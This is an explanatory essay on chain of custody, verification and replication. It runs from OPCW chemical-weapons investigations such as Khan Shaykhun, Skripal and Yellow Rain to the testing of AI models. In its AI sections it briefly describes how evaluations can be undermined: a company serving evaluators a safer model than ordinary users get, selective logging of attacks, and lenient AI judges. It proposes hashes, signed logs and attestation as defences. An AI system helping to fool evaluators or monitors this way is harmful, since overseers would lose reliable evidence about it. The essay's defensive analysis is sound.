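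The 2003 exercise also revealed weaknesses. The OPCW found that its laboratory would need guards around the clock whenever it held real samples. The containers bound for South Africa and the United States left the laboratory on a Friday afternoon and stayed at the transport contractor's headquarters until five o'clock on Sunday morning. For that day and a half, the custody record depends entirely on the fibre-optic seals on the boxes. According to the exercise report, all three laboratories met a 14-day deadline, but in its chronology two of the three results reached the Director-General 17 and 18 days after the samples arrived. The laboratories may have sent them on time. It is much better to find such discrepancies in a rehearsal than in a dispute, and outsiders can find them only when an organisation publishes its dates.

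### What a planted sample does to the odds

Custody can easily look like paperwork beside the real science in the laboratory. A simple calculation suggests that it often matters more.

Suppose a test detects sarin in 99% of the samples that contain it and wrongly reports it in 0.1% of those that don't. A positive result then multiplies the odds that the sample contains sarin by 0.99/0.001, or 990. If nobody could have tampered with the sample, the odds that an attack took place rise by the same factor. A reader who thought an attack was 10% likely before the test (odds of 1 to 9) would then think it about 99% likely (odds of 110 to 1).

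Now suppose that, if there was no attack, there is a 5% chance that someone planted sarin in the sample. A planted sample will test positive, so the chance of a positive result without an attack is

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051.

The test is as accurate as before, but the factor falls to 0.99/0.051, or about 19, and the same reader ends up only 68% confident.

The natural response is to send the sample to another laboratory. This barely helps, because a second honest laboratory will also find the planted sarin. The table gives the factor by which the odds rise when every laboratory reports sarin, assuming that their errors are independent:

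| Chance of planting, if there was no attack | One laboratory | Two laboratories |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19.4 | 19.6 |
| 1% | 90 | 98 |
| 0.1% | 495 | 979 |
| zero | 990 | 980,100 |

The last figure is unrealistic because real laboratories share methods and reference data, but the pattern is more robust than the numbers. However good the chemistry, the factor cannot exceed one divided by the chance of planting, so a 5% chance limits it to 20. Cutting that chance to 0.1% restores the factor to 495 with a single laboratory. A second laboratory adds much only after the chance of planting has been cut in this way.

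If a second sample arrives by a separate route, and each sample has an independent 5% risk of having been planted, the factors multiply to about 380. This depends on the routes really being separate, because two samples from the same armed group are worth little more than one.

The 5% is invented, and an opponent can always name a higher number. But the number has to fit the circumstances, and very few groups have any sarin to plant.

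### Khan Shaykhun

On the morning of 4 April 2017, people in Khan Shaykhun, an opposition-held town in northern Syria, began to collapse with pinpoint pupils and convulsions. The FFM estimated that about 100 people died. An advance team left The Hague within 24 hours, but no FFM inspector ever reached the town. At first the risks were too great and the team lacked permission. Later the Director-General decided that a visit would add too little to justify the danger.

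The custody of the soil was therefore weak. Other people had chosen where to dig, and the environmental samples reached the team between one week and two months after the attack. Most came with photographs, video or testimony about their collection, but the OPCW (2017) acknowledged that "the entire chain of custody could not be categorically verified". United Nations guidance, in UNODA's *Procedures for sample collection, handling, storage, transport, and analysis*, gives investigators three options for samples that others have taken: accept the existing analysis, test the samples again, or take new ones. The FFM could not take new ones, so it retested what it received. It also ranked each piece of evidence partly by how many people had handled it.

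The human samples were much stronger evidence. On 5 April, the day after the attack, two team members attended the autopsies of three victims in a neighbouring country, watched pathology staff remove tissue and took custody of it. All three bodies tested positive for sarin or a sarin-like substance. Three days later the team watched hospital staff draw blood from ten patients into vials the team had brought. Seven of the ten tested positive. An eleventh person gave blood in front of the team on 1 May and also tested positive, almost four weeks after the attack. The two outside laboratories agreed on these results.

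The negative results make the positive ones more credible. One of the three patients who tested negative appeared to have ordinary trauma injuries, so his result is unsurprising if the tests were working. The FFM also disclosed an awkward result, a negative test on the hair of a dead victim whose blood, brain, liver and lung tested positive.

Planted evidence is a poor explanation for these results, because anyone faking them would have had to poison living people with sarin and kill some of them, which would itself have been a chemical attack. But the inspectors' custody began only when the blood was drawn, and the blood could not show where the patients had breathed the sarin. The FFM relied on witnesses and medical records to establish that.

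According to Truthdig's *Syria's Alleged Sarin-Gas Attack*, an article critical of the investigation, Russia objected that inspectors had visited neither the town nor Shayrat, the air base that allegedly supplied the weapon. It also objected that they had relied on patients who had fled to Turkey, and that both FFM team leaders were British. The leaders' nationality doesn't show whether a blood sample is reliable, although an organisation that expected the complaint could have chosen team leaders from different countries. The objection about access was fair, since the FFM itself wrote that collecting evidence on site would have been the most valuable input.

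Material from the accused government did a lot to close the gap. On 18 June the FFM collected soil samples and metal fragments from a Syrian government research centre in Barzah, which had already analysed them. The OPCW's laboratory and outside laboratories analysed them again. Samples from both sides of the war contained sarin, and they matched the OPCW's own samples from victims. The Century Foundation, an American think tank, credits these results with easing the worries about tampering. An opposition activist could not have doctored samples in the government's hands, and the government had no obvious reason to add sarin to them. In the calculation above, the government's samples were therefore close to a separate route.

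Both routes started at the same crater, though, so samples from either side would have contained sarin if someone had released it there as a provocation. The government's material therefore countered the charge that somebody had doctored the samples afterwards, but it did not show who had released the sarin. Al-Bab (2017) argued at the time that, because Syria accepted that sarin was present, there was no point in further talk of hoaxes or bombed fertiliser stores, and the remaining question was who had used it.

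In October 2017 the OPCW-UN Joint Investigative Mechanism (2017) reported on marker chemicals, the impurities that a particular manufacturing process leaves behind. It compared the Khan Shaykhun sarin with precursor from the stockpile that Syria had given up in 2014. It concluded that the sarin was most likely made with precursor from that stockpile, and it held the Syrian government responsible. Access to some sarin would not have been enough to forge this match, but someone who had stolen the right precursor could have produced it, so the markers support the attribution only together with the other evidence about the attack. The comparison also depends on a second chain of custody, the one for the stockpile samples.

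Syria did not contest the presence of sarin, but the Security Council and the OPCW's Executive Council remained deadlocked throughout 2017 over whether the Syrian government was responsible for chemical attacks (Hart, *Allegations of use of chemical weapons in Syria*). Chain of custody had helped support the narrower conclusion that sarin was present. Later investigators did not rely on custody alone either. In its first report, the IIT said its conclusions rested on the "combination, consistency, and corroboration" of everything it had gathered (OPCW 2020, which also sets out the custody rules).

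The FFM's report also gives the wrong date for one of the hospital visits, "Saturday, 8 May 2017". That day was a Monday, and the blood from the visit had already reached the OPCW's laboratory on 12 April. The report gives the correct date, 8 April, elsewhere, so this is plainly a typing error. But a custody record consists largely of dates and names, and a hostile reader could use one impossible date to cast doubt on the rest.

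### The soil sample from Al-Shifa

A powerful state can also make an accusation that rests on a weak sample. On 20 August 1998, two weeks after bombers attacked the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, US cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. US officials said that a soil sample from near the factory contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX. Someone working for the CIA had secretly collected the sample.

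Almost every step in the OPCW's procedure was missing. Sudan received none of the soil. The United States published neither the laboratory's report nor a record of who had held the sample, and it opposed Sudan's request for a UN investigation. Outside chemists suggested that a laboratory might have confused EMPTA with a similar agricultural insecticide, and nobody outside the government could rule this out. The risk of exposing whoever collected the soil could justify some of the secrecy, and the United States said it had other intelligence about the factory, but neither gave a neutral reader a reason to believe the claim.

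Suppose a neutral reader had thought there was a 5% chance that the factory handled ingredients for chemical weapons, and a 5% chance that the sample was planted or mishandled. A positive result, even from a laboratory as good as the one in the calculation, would have raised her first estimate to only about 50%, which is weak grounds for a missile strike.

The factory's owner later hired an American chemist, whose samples from the ruins contained no EMPTA. This evidence had defects too, because the owner paid for it and the site had been through an explosion, a fire and several weeks of weather before the samples were taken. In 1999 the US government released the owner's frozen assets after he sued, but it did not withdraw its claim. Splitting a sample at the start and giving one half to a neutral party could have settled much of the argument.

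### Fingerprints for models

With AI, the evidence consists almost entirely of files. At Khan Shaykhun, the FFM was less thorough with files than with blood samples. It received 415 photographs and 178 videos during interviews, locked memory cards before viewing them and worked from copies, but it did not forensically analyse the data embedded in the files. An AI evaluator can do considerably better at little expense.

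The basic tool is a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common version, produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string. If anyone changes even one of the billions of numbers in a model's weights, the string changes completely, and nobody knows a practical way to build a different file that gives the original string. If an evaluator publishes the hash of the weights, anyone with a copy can check that they have the same model.

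Publishing a hash of the tested weights works best for open-weight models such as GLM-5.2. If the hash matches the developer's release, there is almost no chance that the evaluator tested a doctored copy. A laboratory needs sealed vials, escorts and several weeks to provide similar assurance about a physical sample.

A hash shows only whether two files are identical. Many people run compressed copies of open models, with the weights rounded to save memory. A compressed copy may behave almost identically to the original, but its hash won't match, and the mismatch looks no different from that of a copy retrained to drop its refusals. The result of a test also depends on more than the weights, so a version record should list the instructions given to the model, the tools it could use, the length of its answers and the software that ran it. Such a record might have explained why two official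 assessments gave GLM-5.2 different scores on ExploitBench.

The outputs need protection as well, because anyone can type a fake transcript. The evaluator can record them in a log and sign it with a secret digital key. Each entry contains the hash of the entry before it, so changing an old entry breaks every later link. The evaluator could still rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To make such a rewrite detectable, it can send the latest hash each evening to someone it does not control, such as a foreign institute or the developer itself. The hash reveals nothing about the log's contents, but if they are later changed, the recipient can prove it.

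A log can be intact but incomplete. If evaluators try 300 attacks and log only the 30 that worked best, the signature will be valid but the record will be misleading. They can reduce suspicion of selective logging by depositing a hash of their test plan before they start and by numbering every attempt.

A company that runs a model on its own servers could sign each answer as it sends it. The company could not then deny that its system produced the answer, and it would have its own copy of the exchange, much as an inspected state keeps part of each soil sample. Some companies will refuse, but evaluators can at least report the refusal.

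Hardware attestation lets a distant evaluator verify which program a chip is running. The maker builds a secret key into the chip. When a program starts, the chip computes the program's hash and signs a statement that the program is running, which the evaluator can check against the maker's public key. If the program also hashes the model's weights as it loads them, the statement covers the model too. The evaluator must still trust the chip's maker and assume that nobody has extracted the key. American companies design most of the leading AI chips, so Beijing would have an obvious reason to doubt their attestations, and Washington would be unlikely to accept one from a Chinese chip. To address this problem, *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic into and out of a cluster of AI chips without relying on any processor that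 both sides have to trust.

### What these records cannot show

Even a perfect record covers only the version the evaluators tested, which may not be the one people now use. A company could publish the hash of each version it deploys, but outsiders would have to trust that those hashes matched the versions in use unless attestation also covered the machines serving ordinary customers.

The problem is worse when evaluators can reach a model only over the internet, because the company can change it during a test without telling them. Evaluators can look for changes by asking the same set of questions at the start and end, but small changes take many questions to detect. If the share of harmful requests that a model refuses drops from 90% to 80%, evaluators would need about 200 questions in each round for an 80% chance of noticing. This check also fails if the company recognises the evaluators'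 accounts and gives them a safer model than everyone else. Evaluators could open accounts under other names, but that is uncomfortably close to what American agencies complain about Chinese distillers doing.

Runs also do not repeat exactly. Language models usually choose each word partly at random, and switching this off does not fully solve the problem. Computers round numbers, so the order of an addition can affect the result. In standard computer arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 comes out very slightly larger than 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A busy server may group its calculations differently from one moment to the next, and a tiny difference can make the model choose another word, after which the rest of the answer diverges.

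A government could exploit this by rerunning a published test and announcing that the dangerous behaviour did not occur. Kimi K3 completed the British and American institutes' simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an honest critic who makes ten more attempts has a 35% chance of seeing no successes (0.9^10). That result would be genuine but would hardly count against the finding. Evaluators should report how many attempts they made and how often the behaviour occurred, and say in advance what rerun result would contradict their finding.

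Custody also cannot make a poor test informative. *Position* (2026) argues that behavioural testing cannot verify the safety claims that governments now want from developers. It also argues that hardware checks and compute records mostly concern the infrastructure around a model, while regulators need evidence about the model itself. This strong claim seems more convincing for reassuring findings than for alarming ones, because a single well-logged run can support an alarming finding.

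### Verification between the United States and China

Most of these methods assume that the evaluator already has the model or its outputs. An agreement between rival governments would have to cover systems that neither wants to show the other. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case. The paper, published by the Safe AI Forum on 24 November, has both Chinese and Western authors. It examines how to turn broad goals into concrete, checkable claims, and discusses oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification as complementary approaches. According to the paper, the mechanisms vary in maturity, and practical arrangements need further research and testing.

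The most familiar approach is oversight, in which people examine companies and their records. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the EU, the United States and China already have laws or initiatives under which official bodies carry out audits, but that developers' reports about themselves are no substitute for external checks. It also recommends protecting whistleblowers who can confirm or contradict their employers' claims. A government could start using this approach immediately. Its weakness in a dispute is that a state can question the auditors' impartiality because of their nationality or employer, as happened to the FFM's British team leaders.

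Cryptographic proofs reduce the need to trust the people reporting a result. Lawfare explains how they could work in a possible US-China treaty. One side runs an agreed program on its private data, then shows the other the result and evidence that the correct program ran on the correct data, without revealing the data. The cryptography can tie a result to a particular file, but somebody must still establish that the file is the model that matters. Otherwise, it could be the equivalent of a planted sample. Hashes and signatures are already routine, but proving every step of a large model's calculation takes far more computation than running the model.

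This approach has attracted some interest in China. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, an August 2026 commentary from Tsinghua University, Dong calls for tamper-evident records of which model ran, which tools it used and what it did, and stresses that the developer need not be the only one holding them. American and Chinese evaluators would want something close to this from companies in each other's countries.

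Infrastructure-based checks examine chips, cables and buildings. They are probably the least mature group of checks, though some need little new technology. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) found, on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, that existing hardware could verify some international agreements, while others would need major investment in new equipment. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* mentions network taps, power monitors and ways to prove that memory has been erased, and argues for layering such tools on top of intelligence, audits and whistleblowers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that a treaty body needs substantially different things from hardware than a national regulator does. A regulator can fine a company that tampers with a monitor,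 but a treaty body may have to deal with tampering ordered by a government.

In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, Baker (2023) recommends starting with an incomplete verification system that governments can extend when they have the will. The strongest systems in nuclear arms control have had no known major failures, and nearly all of them grew out of weaker ones. The weaker systems did fail, however. The IAEA's earlier safeguards concentrated on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly missed undeclared ones. Signed records from every declared data centre would likewise give no information about chips that a government had not declared, so inspectors would have to look for those by other means, such as satellites, purchasing records and informants.

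## Independent replication and peer review

A complete record shows what the testers did, but somebody still has to check whether they did it well. An accused government will often say that nobody independent has confirmed the finding, and the accuser will reply that experts have reviewed it. Both can be right, because "reviewed" can mean several kinds of checking that catch different mistakes.

### Four ways to check a finding

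In an internal review, colleagues read the draft before it goes out. They know the methods and can see confidential material, so they are good at catching slips and overstated conclusions, but they probably share the team's assumptions. In external peer review, outside specialists read the report and may think of an explanation that nobody inside considered, but they usually have to take the data as given. A reviewer who reads that a sample contained 143 parts per million of a toxin can't tell whether the laboratory's glassware was dirty.

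A reanalysis goes further, because another team works out the result for itself from the same data or part of the same sample. In a fresh test, a team collects new samples or runs the AI model again.

| Check | Starting point | Good at catching | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal review | The draft and the files | Slips, overstated conclusions | Assumptions that everyone in the organisation shares |
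| External peer review | The written report | Overlooked explanations, weak methods | Faulty or invented data |
| Reanalysis | The same data or sample | Mistakes in code, statistics or laboratory work | A bad sample, badly chosen questions |
| Fresh test | New samples or new runs | Flukes, contaminated samples | Faults in a method that both teams use |

Checkers are independent only if they would make different mistakes. Two laboratories that compare their readings with the same faulty reference library will misidentify the same chemical. Reviewers paid by the same ministry may all, without any dishonesty, look harder for errors in results it dislikes than in results it wants.

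There is a simple formula for how much this matters. Suppose *n* checkers estimate the same quantity with errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two checkers' errors is ρ (0 if the errors are unrelated, 1 if they are identical). Their average is then only as accurate as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

fully independent checkers. With a correlation of 0.5, ten checkers are worth 1.8 independent ones, and even a thousand would be worth less than two. A second checker from a different country, with a different method and a different paymaster, is therefore usually a better investment than several more from the original circle.

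### Proficiency tests and hidden controls

The OPCW relies on national laboratories, which it calls designated laboratories, to analyse its samples. A laboratory must pass regular proficiency tests to qualify. In each test, it receives samples of unknown content, which may contain small amounts of relevant chemicals mixed with distracting substances, and has about two weeks to report what is there. It needs at least two top grades and one second grade in its last three tests. A laboratory that reports a relevant chemical that is not in the sample fails the test.

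Punishing false positives this severely makes sense when a positive result may lead to an accusation against a government. But it also gives a laboratory a reason not to report a doubtful trace, so the system probably protects better against false positives than against missed chemicals.

A laboratory knows when it is taking a proficiency test and can give the work to its best chemists. The OPCW therefore also hides control samples among the real ones, like the look-alike vials in its 2003 rehearsal. Some controls contain a chemical, to test whether the laboratory detects it, and others are blank, to test for false positives. In April 2018 one of these controls became the subject of an international dispute.

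### The Skripal samples

On 4 March 2018, a nerve agent put the former Russian spy Sergei Skripal, his daughter Yulia and a police officer in hospital in Salisbury, England. Britain blamed Russia and said the attackers had smeared a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents developed in the Soviet Union, on Skripal's door handle. Russia denied responsibility. At Britain's request, a team from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) took its own samples, and four designated laboratories analysed them. According to the OPCW's *Incident in Salisbury UK* (2018), the organisation sent its report to Britain on 12 April and, again at Britain's request, to all other member states. It released a summary to the public.

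Two days later Sergei Lavrov, Russia's foreign minister, said that Moscow had obtained confidential information from the Spiez laboratory in Switzerland. RFE/RL reported that he cited a document dated 27 March and said the samples contained BZ, a chemical that incapacitates people but does not normally kill them. He added that the United States and Britain had BZ in their arsenals and that Russia had never developed it. Lavrov acknowledged that the laboratory had also found A-234, a Novichok, but argued that such a high concentration would have killed the Skripals. According to Al-Bab's *Deniers of chemical attacks in Syria*, the Russian outlet Sputnik then pointed out that the OPCW's published text did not mention BZ.

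The Swiss laboratory could not defend itself because, as its spokesman told Russian reporters on 16 April, its contract with the OPCW bound it to confidentiality. Arms Control Law's *Novichok between opinion and fact* (2018) quotes him as adding that only the OPCW could confirm what Lavrov had said.

Ahmet Üzümcü answered on 18 April in the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2018). He explained that the OPCW's own laboratory had put 3Q, a chemical used to make BZ, into a control sample, and that two designated laboratories had found and reported it. It had nothing to do with the samples from Salisbury. On this account the laboratories found 3Q, not BZ itself, so Al-Bab is slightly wrong to write that the laboratory had detected BZ. Russia's foreign ministry remained sceptical, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia Dismisses Chemical Watchdog's Spy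 Poisoning Probe as 'Strange'* (2018).

Both laboratories found 3Q in the control sample, though they had no reason to expect it, and reported it even though it did not fit the British account. This is evidence that they did not merely confirm what they had heard on the news. But two successes in two attempts are weak statistical evidence, since a method that detected 3Q only 22% of the time would still succeed twice in a row about one time in 20 (0.22² ≈ 0.05). The main reason to trust the laboratories is their years of proficiency tests. The OPCW would also need a blank sample to check for false positives, because a control containing 3Q cannot test for them.

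The OPCW had also prepared the control, so a government that distrusted the organisation had to take its word for what was in the vial. A cryptographic hash could have reduced this problem. Before sending out the samples, the OPCW could have written down the contents of each control together with a long random number, and published the hash of that text. The random number would have stopped outsiders from identifying a control early by hashing the names of a few hundred likely chemicals until one matched. Once the laboratories had reported, the OPCW could have released the text for anyone to check against the hash. This would have proved that the OPCW had not invented its explanation after Lavrov spoke, though not what was in the vial.

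Secrecy gave Lavrov's claim four days to spread. The OPCW does not pass full laboratory reports to member states, to protect the laboratories' identities, and Üzümcü said that his staff would not respond publicly to governments' statements. The contents of a control sample have to stay secret until the laboratories report, but they had reported by 12 April. The OPCW could have disclosed in its public summary that the laboratories had also received controls, and named the chemicals in them, without identifying any laboratory. Üzümcü said that the report itself reflected the 3Q result. If he meant the report that went to all member states, Moscow could have recognised the control before Lavrov spoke, but the public could not.

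### Yellow rain

On 13 September 1981 Alexander Haig, the US Secretary of State, announced "physical evidence" that Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia were using trichothecenes, poisons that moulds produce. Hmong refugees from Laos had described aircraft spraying a yellow material that fell like rain and made people ill, and some had handed in leaves with yellow spots. Attempts to replicate the US laboratory results later failed.

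*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) uses declassified memos to reconstruct what lay behind the speech. The physical evidence was one leaf and stem sample from Cambodia, analysed by a University of Minnesota laboratory. On 31 August the State Department asked army medical intelligence staff to prepare the result for release. The staff thought this "ill-advised" because no other laboratory had confirmed the result. Three days later, Haig was advised in a memo to delay the news to secure "the maximum impact".

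Defence laboratories in four countries never confirmed the trichothecene findings. The US Army's chemical laboratory took until October 1982 to develop a method it trusted, and then found no trichothecenes in any sample from the region. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, put its eventual total at 251 environmental samples. Britain's laboratory at Porton Down found none in about 70 samples, and Swedish and French defence laboratories also found none. The most telling comparison involves a yellow powder from Laos in which Minnesota had reported 143 parts per million of the trichothecene T-2, the highest level it found in any sample from an alleged attack. The US Army and Porton Down each tested a portion of the same powder with methods that should have detected a few parts per million, and neither found any.

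If only 5% of such samples had contained detectable toxin, the chance of 251 negatives in a row would have been 0.95^251, or about three in a million. Even a rate of 1.2% would have produced such a run only about one time in 20. This calculation assumes that the toxins survived storage, which US intelligence analysts disputed. Meselson and Robinson reply that pure T-2 is stable and that no experiment has shown it decaying under the laboratories' storage conditions. But the body clears these toxins quickly. An army study of monkeys found that a blood test for T-2's main breakdown product was useful only within six hours of exposure. Refugees had given blood weeks after the alleged attacks, so the positive blood results were suspicious in themselves.

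Contamination is a likely explanation for the Minnesota laboratory's positive results. The laboratory had published more than 20 papers in four years on work with larger amounts of the same toxins, and the army and Porton Down found that they needed new glassware for every analysis. A 1987 internal US report listed positive results from Minnesota for 24 of 146 unexposed controls (16%). The laboratory's published rate for alleged victims was higher, at nearly 40% of about 80 blood and urine samples. But some people gave several samples, and contamination tends to affect whole batches, so the difference is poor evidence of poisoning. Meselson and Robinson acknowledge that only an audit of the original records could establish whether the 1987 report was right.

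In January 1982, about three years after the first samples reached American investigators, a scientist at Porton Down noticed under an ordinary microscope that the yellow material was mostly pollen. US officials replied that the Soviets had added the pollen on purpose to help the poison lodge in people's lungs, and an army analyst called it a "very clever mixture".

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist, and a colleague then invited critics from other fields, which the government had not done. Their April 1983 workshop brought together 35 people, including botanists, chemists, anthropologists and the State Department official who had put forward the pollen theory. Joan Nowicke, a pollen specialist at the Smithsonian Institution, had found that the pollen came from Southeast Asian plant families and that no two spots contained the same mixture, which would be odd for a factory product. As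 the meeting ended, a botanist suggested calling Thomas Seeley, a Yale zoologist who had studied wild honeybees in Thailand. Seeley said the spots were bee faeces. The pollen grains were hollow, as they are after bees digest them.

Nobody knew yet whether these bees defecated together in numbers that could look like a spray. In March 1984, Meselson, Seeley and a Thai bee expert went to find out. Near Chiang Mai, they watched bees, flying almost too high to see, drop hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more within a few minutes. A US government team saw smaller showers the next month, including one that fell on the team's doctor and interpreter.

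The same team re-interviewed refugees. A man who had described seeing six deaths "with his own eyes" now said that he had heard about them from others. A State Department official, when asked why every sample contained pollen, said, "I have no idea how the Soviets produce this stuff." In November 1985 the team told Washington that its information about attacks on the Hmong was too incomplete or implausible to support any conclusion. The government did not publish this finding, and it repeated the charge in its 1987 report to Congress on Soviet treaty violations. It has never withdrawn the charge.

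Britain made matters worse by withholding Porton Down's negative results until May 1986. Meanwhile, people in the US government and the press claimed that Britain was hiding confirmation of the charge to avoid upsetting the Soviet Union. As with BZ, others could make up what the laboratory results contained because they were unpublished.

Much of this account comes from Meselson and his colleagues, who were parties to the dispute. Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, later reviewed a large body of declassified evidence and concluded that it "strongly supports" the claim that chemical or biological weapons were used, but does not prove it. The bee explanation accounts for the yellow spots, and the failed replications discredit the toxin analyses, but neither rules out every kind of attack. Very little evidence still supports Haig's specific charge of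 trichothecene warfare.

In a letter to Scientific American (1986), Seeley, Nowicke, Meselson and Guillemin named three conditions for calling such a chemical result unequivocal: another laboratory confirms it independently, the chemists analyse control samples at the same time and disclose the results, and somebody can vouch for the samples. The Minnesota results met none of them. Outsiders discovered the role of bees, but chemists employed by the United States and its allies produced most of the negative results. Their governments did not prevent them from running new tests, though some governments were slow to publish the results.

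### Joint tests of AI models

AI institutes also describe their work as joint, which can mean several things. In November 2024 the American and British institutes published their first joint test, of an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes it as "separate but complementary tests". Dividing the work this way lets the institutes test more, but one institute's results will not necessarily reveal the other's mistakes.

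An exercise that the two institutes ran with Singapore in the same autumn was much closer to replication. All three gave the same public benchmarks to the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* records the scores:

| Benchmark | Singapore | UK | US |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics), % correct | 89.9, corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 96.4 ± 0.5 |
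| SQuAD2.0 (reading comprehension), F1 score | 77.5 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | 82.7 ± 0.3 |

The teams exchanged code and transcripts for GSM8K and traced the differences to how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much the model could write before it was cut off. After the correction, all three scores were close. GSM8K has 1,319 test questions, so a score of about 95% has a standard error of 0.6 points, and the margins in the table are evidently standard errors. The remaining gap of 1.6 points between the British and American scores is about twice the standard error of the difference, so small differences in method may remain.

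Singapore's problem came to light because its score differed from the other two. If all three teams had made the same mistake, their scores would have agreed and nobody would have looked for it. Evaluators who search for bugs only when results differ will drift towards agreement, whether or not the agreed figure is right. They can avoid this by checking a random sample of transcripts every time.

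On the reading test, the scores differed because of how the teams instructed the model, not because of a bug. The American team had spent extra time on its instructions and asked the model to reason step by step, while the others gave basic instructions. The American team got a higher F1 score, which combines how much of what the model answers is correct with how much of the correct answer it gives. That score is more relevant to a question about misuse, because a determined attacker would also work on the instructions. The lower scores may better describe what an ordinary user gets. In a dispute, each side could truthfully quote the number that suited it.

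The group, since renamed the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. Members share benchmarks and testing software, which prevents many errors but could also spread a single error to all of them. CAISI wrote in February 2026 that it would "continue to advocate for U.S. interests" in the network's discussions. China would have some reason to count agreement among the ten members as fewer than ten independent confirmations.

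### Why scores differ

The network's third exercise, whose listed participants do not include the United States, examined how test settings affect a model's score. The evaluators tested two models, labelled E and F, on two sets of hacking puzzles, Intercode and Cybench, changing one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results.

One setting was temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its next word. The model gives each candidate word *i* a score zᵢ, and the software picks the word with a probability proportional to

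exp(zᵢ / T),

where T is the temperature. Take two candidates that have probabilities of 90% and 10% at a temperature of 1. At 0.55, the lowest setting in the exercise, the less likely word comes up 1.8% of the time. At 1.15, the highest, it comes up 12.9% of the time. An agent makes thousands of such choices while attacking a puzzle, so a high temperature gives it many more chances to wander off.

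Model E did worse at high temperatures and Model F hardly changed. Seah and colleagues suggest the difference arose because the evaluators had also restricted Model F to its more probable words, so temperature had less effect on it. UK AISI's web summary, *International joint testing exercise*, reverses the results, with F declining and E largely unaffected. Since the full report explains its version in detail, the summary is probably wrong.

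The exercise also shows that one set of runs can support two descriptions. On Intercode, Model F solved 56.5% of tasks with the standard instructions and 50.8% with a more structured version, and the report's section on instructions concludes that structured instructions reduce performance. In a statistical model fitted to all the runs, the instructions had no significant effect. Both can be right if the effect is real but too small to distinguish from chance with this much data.

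Without direct access to Python, the agents ran it through the command line instead, and their success rates fell only a little. But on Intercode, this made Model E process 13 times as much text and Model F 120 times as much. Under a tight limit on text, they could have failed many more tasks without the tool. UK AISI reports that the agents ran into faults in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed, so the scores may understate what the models can do.

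The choice of benchmark mattered far more than any of these settings. With standard instructions, Model E solved 67.5% of the Intercode tasks and 10.5% of the Cybench tasks, although both benchmarks measure hacking. So when two institutes disagree about a model's hacking ability, it makes sense to compare their tasks before comparing their prompts.

Scoring rules can produce gaps just as wide. On 45 of the 79 Intercode tasks, Model F succeeded in some attempts and failed in others. A model that solves a task 20% of the time scores 20% if the evaluators average its attempts, but has an 89% chance of passing (1 − 0.8^10) if they count at least one success in ten attempts as a pass.

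Another AI model often grades the answers. In a separate part of the exercise, on fraud and leaks of private information, two models judged whether agents had behaved safely. They disagreed with human graders in about 23% and 28% of cases, and were more lenient for most languages. The humans could see the models' verdicts while grading, which may have made them more likely to agree, so the true rate of disagreement may be higher.

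A lenient judge can considerably inflate a reported safety rate. Suppose an agent behaves safely in 40% of tasks, and the judge wrongly passes 30% of the unsafe runs and wrongly fails 10% of the safe ones. The judge is wrong in 22% of cases, much like the better of the two models, and reports a safety rate of 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 54%. Evaluators who know the judge's error rates can reverse this calculation and recover the 40%. To learn those rates, they need humans to grade a random sample without seeing the judge's verdicts.

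### What a margin of error covers

Two competent teams can also attach different margins of error to the same score. NIST argues in AI 800-3, a document on the statistics of evaluations, that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model to analyse their results. Readers can then tell what a margin of error measures.

The margin might describe how far the score would move if the evaluators ran the same tasks again, or how far it would move with new tasks of the same kind. For *n* tasks and *k* attempts at each, the standard error for new tasks is

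√(V/n + W/(nk)),

where V measures how much the success rate varies from task to task, and W measures the luck involved in a single attempt. To describe the same tasks, the evaluators drop V/n. As an example, take a benchmark of 40 tasks, about the size of the one behind Kimi K3's hacking score. Suppose a model solves half of them 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, so that its average is 50%, V is 0.16 and W is 0.09:

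| Attempts per task | Standard error, same tasks | Standard error, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.7 points | 7.9 points |
| 5 | 2.1 points | 6.7 points |
| 10 | 1.5 points | 6.5 points |

Repeating each task soon stops improving the estimate of a model's general hacking ability, because the evaluators have still tested only 40 tasks. A team that runs each task ten times and reports a margin of error of 1.5 points has measured performance on those tasks precisely. If it then claims that the model is better at hacking in general, a critic can fairly object that the margin should be more than four times as wide.

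### Who can repeat the test

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published its first guidance on good practice, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. The network asks evaluators to record the model version, the company hosting it, the sampling settings, whether safeguards were on, and the full logs. It also asks them to refine their prompts on one set of tasks and report results from another. Following this guidance would prevent many of the disagreements described above. However, it excludes agents, red-teaming and tests of how a model tends to behave, which are the areas where a government is most likely to dispute a finding.

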